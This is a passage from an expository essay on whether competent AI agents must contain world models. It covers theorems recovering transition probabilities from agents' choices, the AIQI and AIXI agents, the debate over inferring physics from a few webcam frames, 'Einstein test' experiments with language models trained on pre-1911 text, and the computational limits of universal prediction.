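An agent's choices can reveal a probability. In a made-up example, an agent in a windowless room must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns 3 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Clouds bring rain with probability $p$. Someone forces clouds to appear with probability $q$, and forces dry weather otherwise. The chance of rain is then $pq$, so carrying the umbrella earns $3pq - (1-pq) = 4pq - 1$ points on average. An optimal agent starts carrying it when this average reaches zero, at $q = 1/(4p)$. If the agent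 switches at $q = 0.5$, we can infer that $p$ is 0.5.

The same method separates causes from symptoms. Wet pavement goes with rain, but if someone wets the pavement with a hose, the agent's decision about whether to take an umbrella should not change. An agent that took the umbrella because the hose had wet the pavement would lose points.

If an agent is slightly worse than optimal, its choices determine an approximate network. The network's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall in payoff, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after these changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects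 diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also has rare exceptions. For example, a variable that affects only the spread of the payoff, and not its average, doesn't affect the agent's choices. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision can't influence the environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that opens locks or walks through doors. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to such agents, but they didn't prove it.

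### Agents that can achieve many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result for agents that act over many steps, this time with a fixed environment and varying goals.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions to choose from. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, with a limit on their error.

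The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, in the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

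The agent receives a goal as input and acts on it. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best achievable chance is 80% and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it became competent.

Now suppose we want to know how likely a vending machine is to release a can when the agent presses the button. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

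- Turn left first, then press the button ten times, returning to the machine as necessary, and get a can at most $k$ times.
- Turn right first, then do the same, but get a can more than $k$ times.

The agent's first turn reveals which alternative it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.3, the chances of success are as follows.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ cans | Chance of more than $k$ cans | First move of an optimal agent |
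|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

The agent switches at $k=3$, so our estimate is 3 out of 10. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the true probability times the number of attempts. The procedure needs only the agent's first move for each $k$, so nobody has to press the button. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities.

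An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the example, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ always satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

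Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. For $P = 0.3$ and an optimal agent, the estimate of $P$ is off by at most 0.145 at this depth and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. If the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.065 at a depth of 1,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be competent at long goals without having a model, and that becoming this competent is at least as hard as learning how the environment works.

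The conclusion is weaker for rare events. With $P = 0.001$ and a depth of 101, the limit on the error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so a capable agent could treat the event as impossible.

The theorem also leaves open how the agent got its information, and a designer could have built all of it in. The result counts against the third kind of ignorance, never having a model, but an agent could still start without facts and learn them.

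### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. Then they estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors included these:

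| Steps of training | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Each action has at most five possible outcomes, so their average probability is at least 0.2, and an error of 0.031 is fairly small by comparison. Making the goals deeper reduced the error by less and less. The remaining error presumably came mostly from the agents, because more training kept reducing it.

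Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for it to work in practice.

But the experiment doesn't show whether agents without an explicit model acquire one. All of the agents estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned with the estimates. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so it did recover hidden information, but the researchers had designed the agents to use a model.

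### Why one-step goals don't require a model

An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs much less information. Suppose it has two buttons and wants a bell to ring in the next step. It only has to know which button is more likely to ring the bell. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%.

Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal one-step agent can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. Their proof considers environments in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so no procedure can work them out from the choices. Longer goals, however, make the agent compare outcomes of repeated attempts. The agent can't tell whether "at most three cans in ten" is a better bet than "more than three" just by ranking its actions, because the answer depends on the probability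 itself.

A one-step agent may still need some information. When the buttons differ, it has to know which one is better for each goal it might receive. But it does not need a model good enough to simulate the environment.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, such as a chess program that can only try to win, however far ahead it looks. To recover all the transition probabilities, the procedure must be able to give the agent many different goals.

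### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and that see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that chooses at random could hide what it knows. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, it always has at least half the best achievable chance of success, and we learn nothing from its first move. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5. The agent must then favour the better alternative whenever the two differ enough, so we can look for the point where its preference changes. The resulting estimate is slightly worse. For a probability of 0.3, 500 attempts and $\delta = 0.2$, the limit on the error rises from about 0.023 to 0.032.

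Cifuentes also made the goals simpler. In the original procedure, a goal with 50 attempts lists every possible order of successes and failures, about $10^{15}$ alternatives. His goals have only two, such as one success or several failures in a row. Two questions can then be enough to narrow down the probability of success. If an optimal agent chooses three failures in a row over one success, but one success over four failures in a row, that probability must be between 0.276 and 0.318.

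More strangely, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. If the agent wanders and presses buttons at random, it will eventually have pressed the vending machine's button ten times, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to work out which alternative is more likely.

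Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly. So the extension to hidden states depends heavily on how the theorem defines a goal, and is weak evidence about agents with limited senses and time.

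### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model. The agent may not plan with that model, or know its environment in any deeper sense. In the vending machine example, the agent might have only a memorised list of which way to turn for each $k$. We can calculate 0.3 from that list even if the agent never does.

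A sceptic could go further and say that you can read a model into anything. Theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, describe a consistent agent as if it had beliefs and were maximising a utility function. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts entirely at random, which doesn't need them. They argue that their result is different because it recovers the true probabilities of the environment. This seems right, since a random agent's choices would be the same in every environment and so couldn't carry that information.

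Finding out whether an agent uses its model requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language-model architecture to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the network was using it. (Richens and colleagues wouldn't call the representation of the board a world model by itself, because it describes the present state and doesn't predict the next one.)

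How an agent can use its information matters for some purposes, such as predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, but matters less for deciding whether it lacks knowledge. An agent with a memorised list has the relevant information, even if it can't do much else with it.

### Lookup tables and thermostats

A lookup table is the purest case of memorised behaviour. It has one row for every possible history, and each row contains the next action. An agent with a good enough table could act brilliantly without calculating anything.

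The table's knowledge is stored in its rows. If each percept is a single bit, there are $2^{50}$ possible histories after 50 percepts, or about $10^{15}$. With one bit per action, those rows would take up about 140 terabytes, and each further percept doubles the number of rows. To fill in the right actions, a designer needs to know how the environment responds, so the table contains the designer's prior knowledge in a very bulky form.

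A designer could fill in a table correctly by luck. For the lock with 30 switches, the only row that matters contains the 30-bit combination. If the designer chose those bits by tossing coins, the agent would open the lock on its first attempt about once in a billion cases. In those cases it would succeed even though nobody had ever known the combination, but the combination would still be inside the agent, where you could read it off. Relying on luck becomes hopeless when the agent has to open many locks.

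A thermostat seems to be a better counterexample, because it is simple and works without a model of the house. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, but you couldn't use it to predict how long the house takes to warm up.

But the thermostat does rely on one fact, that turning the heating on makes the room warmer. The designer built this into the wiring. If the same thermostat were connected to an air conditioner, it would cool a cold room further. It needs so little information because it has one task and corrects its errors as it goes, so the size of each correction hardly matters. Cases like this support Brooks, and he has a point within their limits. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies only to an agent that must do many long and varied tasks.

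### Universal agents that predict their own rewards

AIXI has an explicit model, since it weighs every computable environment that fits its history. For a long time, all the other agents for which researchers had proved comparable results had one too. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an exception called AIQI.

AIQI predicts its return rather than its percepts. The return is the total reward it will get over a certain number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. Before each action, AIQI uses its hypotheses about the return to predict the return for every action it could take. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead. Once enough steps have passed to know the actual return, it updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

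In the playground slide example from earlier, AIQI would learn that climbing brings more reward than resting at the bottom, without having to predict what it would see at the top. If a television were playing next to the slide, AIXI's hypotheses would have to account for every frame, while AIQI could ignore the television unless watching it helped to predict rewards.

With suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best achievable return in every environment that meets the proof's conditions. The main condition is that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct one about its own returns. This is hard to arrange because those returns depend on its actions, which depend on its hypotheses. The paper's solution uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets programs make consistent predictions about one another.

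So a universal agent can succeed without fully modelling its environment, but AIQI is far from ignorant of it. It has to learn how much reward each action leads to after each history it encounters. Since reward is one of the consequences of its actions, this knowledge is a partial model of the environment, limited to reward.

This is consistent with the theorem about many goals, which doesn't directly apply to AIQI because AIQI pursues a single reward. But suppose a designer announced a different goal each time in AIQI's observations and rewarded it for achieving that goal. If AIQI became competent at enough long goals, in an environment of the kind the theorem covers, we could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. We would need Cifuentes's version of the theorem, because AIQI sometimes acts at random. AIQI would still be model-free, because that term describes how it calculates,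 not what information its policy contains.

AIQI predicts only its own returns. These depend on how it will behave later, so they are less informative about what would happen under another policy. The paper proves that AIQI, unlike AIXI, isn't guaranteed to learn to act well from a history that another policy produced. This could make it harder to teach AIQI by letting a mentor act first.

AIXI works out its best future actions by searching through possible plans. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts what it will do later and chooses its next action on that basis. This replaces much of the planning, but Self-AIXI still infers what its environment is like, so *A Model-Free Universal AI* counts it among the model-based agents.

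*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same idea. Its agents model themselves as part of the universe, so their own actions are evidence about the rest of it. If an agent has reason to think that another agent runs a similar program, it can use what it knows about itself to predict the other one. These agents have more to model than AIXI does because they must also learn about themselves.

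## How much can be inferred from very little data?

A capable agent needs information about its environment, but it might need only a few observations to get it. Perhaps a clever enough agent could learn more from a few frames of video than a person would from hours of it. The best-known version of this idea is in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

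Yudkowsky means that the superintelligence would invent general relativity as a hypothesis and consider it directly, not that it would believe it. The theory would be, in his words, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first video frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

### The alien message

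The apple comes up in the moral of a story about humans. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one about every second. Each flicker carries one bit, because the star gets either brighter or dimmer. The flickering stops after a month and a half, and the 4,194,304 bits turn out to form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each.

Physicists study the grid for ten years and develop two rival theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they already have, the physicists show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata.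 The physicists have to make a major revision after a third grid provides information about accelerations, but the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

The apple example needs three frames for the same reason. Two frames give a velocity, but calculating an acceleration takes at least three.

The story isn't evidence that such guesses would succeed, because its author decided that they would. But Yudkowsky also argues that the limits on inference are far above anything humans achieve, and that people wrongly assume a limit must be low. The limits he accepts are that, on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it across the worlds you consider possible.

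### Counting the bits

The supporting argument is that physical laws take less data to describe than pictures do. In an online discussion of the claim, one commenter guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of Python code. Nobody has measured this, but the guess is good enough for a rough estimate. The other figures below assume a basic webcam and hundredfold compression.

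| Item | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| General relativity, as a one-kilobyte program | 8,000 |
| One frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel | 7.4 million |
| Three frames | 22 million |
| Three frames after hundredfold compression | 221,000 |

Even after compression, the frames hold about 28 times as many bits as the theory. An 8,000-bit program starts with a weight of $2^{-8000}$ under the universal prior, so 8,000 bits of evidence in its favour would make up for its length. (Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't help here, since it limits the total number of errors and promises nothing about the first three frames.)

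Several of these assumptions could be badly wrong. The one-kilobyte figure depends on the programming language, and a language without built-in calculus would need a longer program. The estimate also holds only if the reasoner can search all programs of that length, of which there are up to $2^{8000}$.

The weakest assumption is that the bits in the frames are about physical laws. Most of them record the texture of the apple's skin, the lighting and random noise in the camera's sensor. If two theories of gravity predict these details equally badly, the details don't favour either one. The frames favour a theory only to the extent that it gives them a higher probability than its rivals.

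Taken literally, the claim about the apple is also trivially true for a universal predictor. Such a predictor starts with a list of every computable theory, which includes general relativity if a program can calculate its predictions. The claim is interesting only if the frames help to single out general relativity from the rest of the list.

### What the frames contain

In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized a stronger version of the claim than the one in the story. In this stronger version, the superintelligence gives Newton's theory of gravity a high probability after three frames, and gives general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible, but points out that random typing could also produce the equations, and asks whether the superintelligence would have any reason to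 pick them out.

Even according to the critique, a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from a few frames. If the apple rotates slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, and some markings disappear on one side as new ones appear on the other. The superintelligence could guess from this that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object. From a third frame, it would learn that motion can speed up.

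After that, returns diminish quickly. Frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal compares this with a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which produces an enormous file but no more information than a toy camera would.

Three frames don't even give a precise estimate of the apple's acceleration. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and each pixel covers 1 mm. An apple that starts from rest has fallen 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. If the reasoner knows each position only to the nearest pixel, its estimate of the acceleration can be off by as much as 1.8 m/s², nearly a fifth of the true value. Combining many pixels along the apple's outline would reduce the error. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

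According to Newton's theory, all masses also attract each other. The footage seems to contradict this, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds, it would move each apple by 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in converting the force into an acceleration, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance shielded from the wind.

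### Simpler explanations, and some replies

Many theories explain why an apple falls, and most of them assume less than Newton's. Objects might simply accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, the ground might pull on them through some unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence must assume an object outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. titotal argues that Occam's razor counts against this. Even a superintelligence that made this assumption would have no evidence that the force weakens with the square of the distance rather than, say, the cube.

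The spaceship explanation relies on the same comparison that Einstein started from. In 1907, he realised that acceleration mimics gravity, an idea he later called his "happiest thought". A superintelligence might have the same idea while looking at the apple. But because the two situations look alike from inside a small room, footage from that room can't confirm which one it shows.

Commenters objected to the critique's use of Newton's theory as the default. They argued that general relativity may be about as simple to a mind that has worked out the geometry of curved spaces, since its central equation fits on one line. The critic replied that anyone programming a falling apple would choose a fixed downward acceleration because it is less work. A defender answered that this confuses the theory that is easiest to compute with the one that is simplest to state. The distinction is fair, since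 a universal prior rewards short programs, not fast ones. The critic eventually agreed that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and motion, but not for someone with only three pictures.

Another reply was that the frames show much more than a moving apple, including shadows, colours and drops of water that bend the light. A superintelligence might work out the laws of light from these and go on to relativity, much as physicists did. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and many different mixtures of wavelengths produce the same three numbers. An ordinary camera's noise would also hide most of the fine detail that physicists used.

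The most ambitious reply is that a superintelligence could infer modern physics from the apple's existence, without measuring anything. A purely Newtonian world might not contain stable atoms, let alone fruit trees and people who build webcams, so the superintelligence could work out which simple laws do produce them. The critic had anticipated this reply by using computer graphics for the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Defenders responded that somebody still had to make the pictures, and that a world containing people who make computer graphics also has laws.

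An ideal reasoner might be able to use that argument, but it would first have to simulate a great many universes. It would then get general relativity mainly from studying possible worlds, with the apple as a small hint. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. If a superintelligence had general relativity in mind by the third frame, it would probably be because it had already done a lot of mathematics.

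### From laws to pixels

The estimate of 8,000 bits covered only the laws, but a universal predictor weighs programs that print its actual observations. A program based on general relativity therefore also has to specify how the equations lead to the pixels, including that there is a planet of a certain size, that it has apples, and that a camera is pointing at one of them and encodes light in a particular way. Several people in the discussion thought this part, which they called the bridge, would be much longer than the laws.

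One commenter, who thought the difficulty was manageable, suggested allowing about a megabyte, or 8 million bits, for the bridge. Another program could simply store the compressed pictures and a short rule for moving a red patch down the screen. The pictures take up 221,000 bits in the earlier estimate, so the program containing the physics can save at most about that many bits by predicting them better. After three frames, it is still nearly 8 million bits longer than the other program.

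A longer video can change this, because the program has to include its bridge only once. If the physics saved 1,000 bits in every frame, it would make up for 8 million bits after 8,000 frames, or about four and a half minutes. In practice, the savings would shrink as the scene became familiar, but they would last longer if someone carried the camera around the world. The same commenter guessed that a gigabyte of video from a forest might be enough to infer the basic laws. That is still very little data by human standards, although the guess depends heavily on the size of the bridge.

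Before that point, the favoured hypotheses may look strange. Another commenter expected AIXI to prefer laws that are more complicated than Newton's but describe the pixels more directly. Such a program might describe coloured patches on a flat screen and include no planet. The universal prior does not require a hypothesis to separate the world from the camera, as a physicist would.

### When no reasoner can tell two theories apart

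Suppose that the superintelligence has somehow found the right bridge and has only two theories left, Einstein's ($E$) and Newton's ($N$). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after it has seen the data $x$:

$$\frac{P(E\mid x)}{P(N\mid x)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(x\mid E)}{P(x\mid N)}$$

Only the last fraction depends on the data. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about $GM/Rc^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. This comes to about $7\times10^{-10}$. Over a fall of 21.8 mm, the two theories therefore differ by at most about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ metres, which is less than the width of an atom and some 65 million times smaller than a pixel. (Even this is generous, because the superintelligence also has to estimate the strength of gravity from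 the same frames, and a tiny adjustment to that estimate would absorb most of the difference.)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction is 1 and the pixels don't change the odds, as with green and grue emeralds before 2050. More thought can then change the odds only by revising the prior.

Real measurements contain random errors, and averaging many of them can reveal differences smaller than the error in any one. Suppose two predictions differ by $d$ and each measurement has a typical error of $\sigma$, following a bell curve. On average, each independent measurement adds $d^2/2\sigma^2$ to the natural logarithm of the odds for the true theory. With $d=1.5\times10^{-11}$ metres and $\sigma=1$ mm, this is about $10^{-16}$. To double the odds, the superintelligence would have to watch about six million billion apples fall, which would take 190 million years at one per second.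 Even then, a slight flaw in the lens or a regular draught would spoil the result.

Mercury's orbit provides much better evidence. The orbit slowly rotates, and by the late nineteenth century astronomers knew that it rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) puts the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, and notes that general relativity gives this figure without any adjustment. If astronomers can measure the excess to within 1 arcsecond per century, the formula gives $43^2/2$, or about 920 nats. This is more than 1,300 bits of evidence, which would outweigh a 1,000-bit disadvantage in a theory's program length.

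That figure applies only if Newton's theory is limited to the known planets. Astronomers at the time kept the theory and supposed that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. A Newtonian theory with the right extra planet could account for the same shift, so astronomers needed other observations to distinguish it from general relativity. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919.

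Physicists are in a similar position today with quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. They already have several candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Science 2.0 argues that a powerful AI could add another, perhaps a better one, but could not establish it without experimental evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

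### What did Einstein have to go on?

Einstein had very little data that counted against Newton. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Einstein was mainly troubled by a conflict between ideas. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, while James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism works through fields that spread through space.

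Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that general relativity can't have come from compressing data. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Newton's theory rather than adopt curved geometry, which makes things more complicated before it makes them simpler. This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary training on observations would produce the theory. It applies less to a universal predictor, which doesn't need an error to start considering a theory.

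Einstein's case gives Yudkowsky some support, because it shows that a person can find the right theory with hardly any data in its favour. But Einstein had the physics of the previous two centuries to work with, and he needed a great deal of time. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then wrongly decided that these didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took another two years to return to that approach.

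### Models that stop before relativity

A version of this experiment may be possible with language models. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an "Einstein test". According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), the idea is to train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis says a system that passed would count as artificial general intelligence.

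With a 1911 cut-off, the model would miss only the last four years of Einstein's work on general relativity. It could read his 1905 papers on special relativity, which deals with motion at constant speed, and his 1907 idea about acceleration and gravity. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and that choosing those assumptions is the hard part. A 1911 library contains some of them, so an earlier cut-off would leave more for the model to discover.

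Several groups have trained models on old texts. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis uses a family of small models called GPT-1900. A sister model has a slightly later cut-off, and its model card, *gpt1905 d34*, describes it as having never heard of special relativity. The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). In the table below, tokens are words or pieces of words, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

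| Model | Text from before | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | About 22 billion tokens | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | About 40 billion tokens | 3.3 billion |
| talkie | 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

Hla trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts and then rewarded it for making discoveries. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that Machina Mirabilis failed to discover relativity and quantum physics. The failure is weak evidence about what a more capable system could do, because the models are tiny by current standards.

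It may be hard to build a much stronger model from old text alone. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cut-off would leave less text. Quality also matters, because the text is transcribed from scanned paper. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026) describes tests in which training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

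Talkie can't take the Einstein test, because general relativity was already 15 years old at its training cut-off. Its developers instead asked it to write programs in Python, a 1990s language that its training data can't have covered. With a few examples and 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, but only with single lines of code or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. It did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

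### Has the model really not read the answer?

A success on the Einstein test would be convincing only if the training data contained no trace of relativity, which is difficult to ensure. Information about Franklin Roosevelt becoming president in 1933 reached talkie, although its texts should all date from before 1931. According to The Decoder, this can happen through, for example, wrong dates in library catalogues and later prefaces or footnotes in old books. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during part of its training, which could introduce modern ideas. The standard version of GPT-1900 also includes some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version without it. Another variant, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained on physics texts from as late as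 1904.

Researchers can check whether later text leaked into a model's training data by asking the model about events after the cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events. A right answer about a later event suggests a leak, and even a right answer about an earlier one could come from a modern history book. A modern model chose the events and scored the answers, so the test favours events that are well known today. A model could pass it even if its training data included a stray page on relativity.

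The opposite problem is that a model may know too little about the years just before its cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. When its developers tested it on histories of different years, its predictions of the text began to get gradually worse before the 1840 cut-off. Much of the training text consisted of court chronicles that stop in 1820, because officials compiled the next set only in 1856. Books about any period keep appearing for decades afterwards, so a model with a 1911 cut-off would have relatively little training text about the physics of 1905 to 1911, which is the part it needs most.

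Asking a modern model to forget what it knows doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on five cases in which it had to identify which of two explanations was a new interpretation of the facts. Three cases came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. It still scored 100% on relativity in every version, because it could recognise the theory's characteristic formula whatever the symbols were called.

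Even a model with no leaks would have a lot of information about its environment. A pre-1905 library contains Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and two centuries of astronomical records, including Mercury's unexplained motion. Figures from the model card *gpt1905 d34* allow a rough estimate of the quantity. The model needs about 0.8 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, so at four bytes per token, its 40 billion tokens compress to well over 100 billion bits. The three frames of the apple total 22 million bits uncompressed, and they contain no record of anyone else's experiments.

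## Can computing power make up for missing knowledge?

The estimate for the falling apple assumed a reasoner that could search all programs of 8,000 bits. No real computer could do that, so an agent can be ignorant for lack of computing power as well as for lack of data.

Computing power can sometimes make up for missing knowledge completely. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. An agent with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules, so it would learn nothing from a list of the best moves, although any human player would learn a great deal. By Kolmogorov's measure, the list contains hardly any information beyond the rules, because a short program can generate it by exhaustive search.

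No amount of calculation would reveal the combination of the 30-switch lock, because it doesn't follow from anything the agent knows. Computing power can replace knowledge only if that knowledge follows from information the agent already has, and even then the calculation may require far too much computing power.

### Why no computer can run a universal predictor

If a computer could run the universal predictor, a short program could print the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. But the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program can print, so no computer can run it.

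To add up the weights, you have to know which programs will eventually print the data, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. You could run all programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one that prints the data. The total would approach the true value from below, but you would never know how much was still missing, because a short program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps might still print the right data and reverse the prediction.

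AIXI is even further from being computable. Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice of action, even if it can revise its answer any number of times. However, such an algorithm can settle on an action whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible.

### Levin search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that limits how long each program runs, so that a program that never stops can't block the others. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs in phases, and in phase $k$ it runs each program of length $\ell$, up to $k$ bits, for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. The next phase restarts these programs with twice as many steps.

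If a program of length $\ell$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the check, Levin search finds the solution in at most about

$$4 \times 2^{\ell} \times t$$

steps. For any fixed solution method, $2^\ell$ is a constant, so Levin search is as fast as the best method up to a constant factor. But for a method with a 1,000-bit program, that constant has 302 digits.

Suppose that the shortest program that solves a problem is 100 bits long, and that a computer can test a trillion programs per second. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, programs of this length. If the designer already knows 60 of the bits, about $10^{12}$ programs remain.

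| Bits known in advance | Programs to try | Time needed | Limit on a universal predictor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
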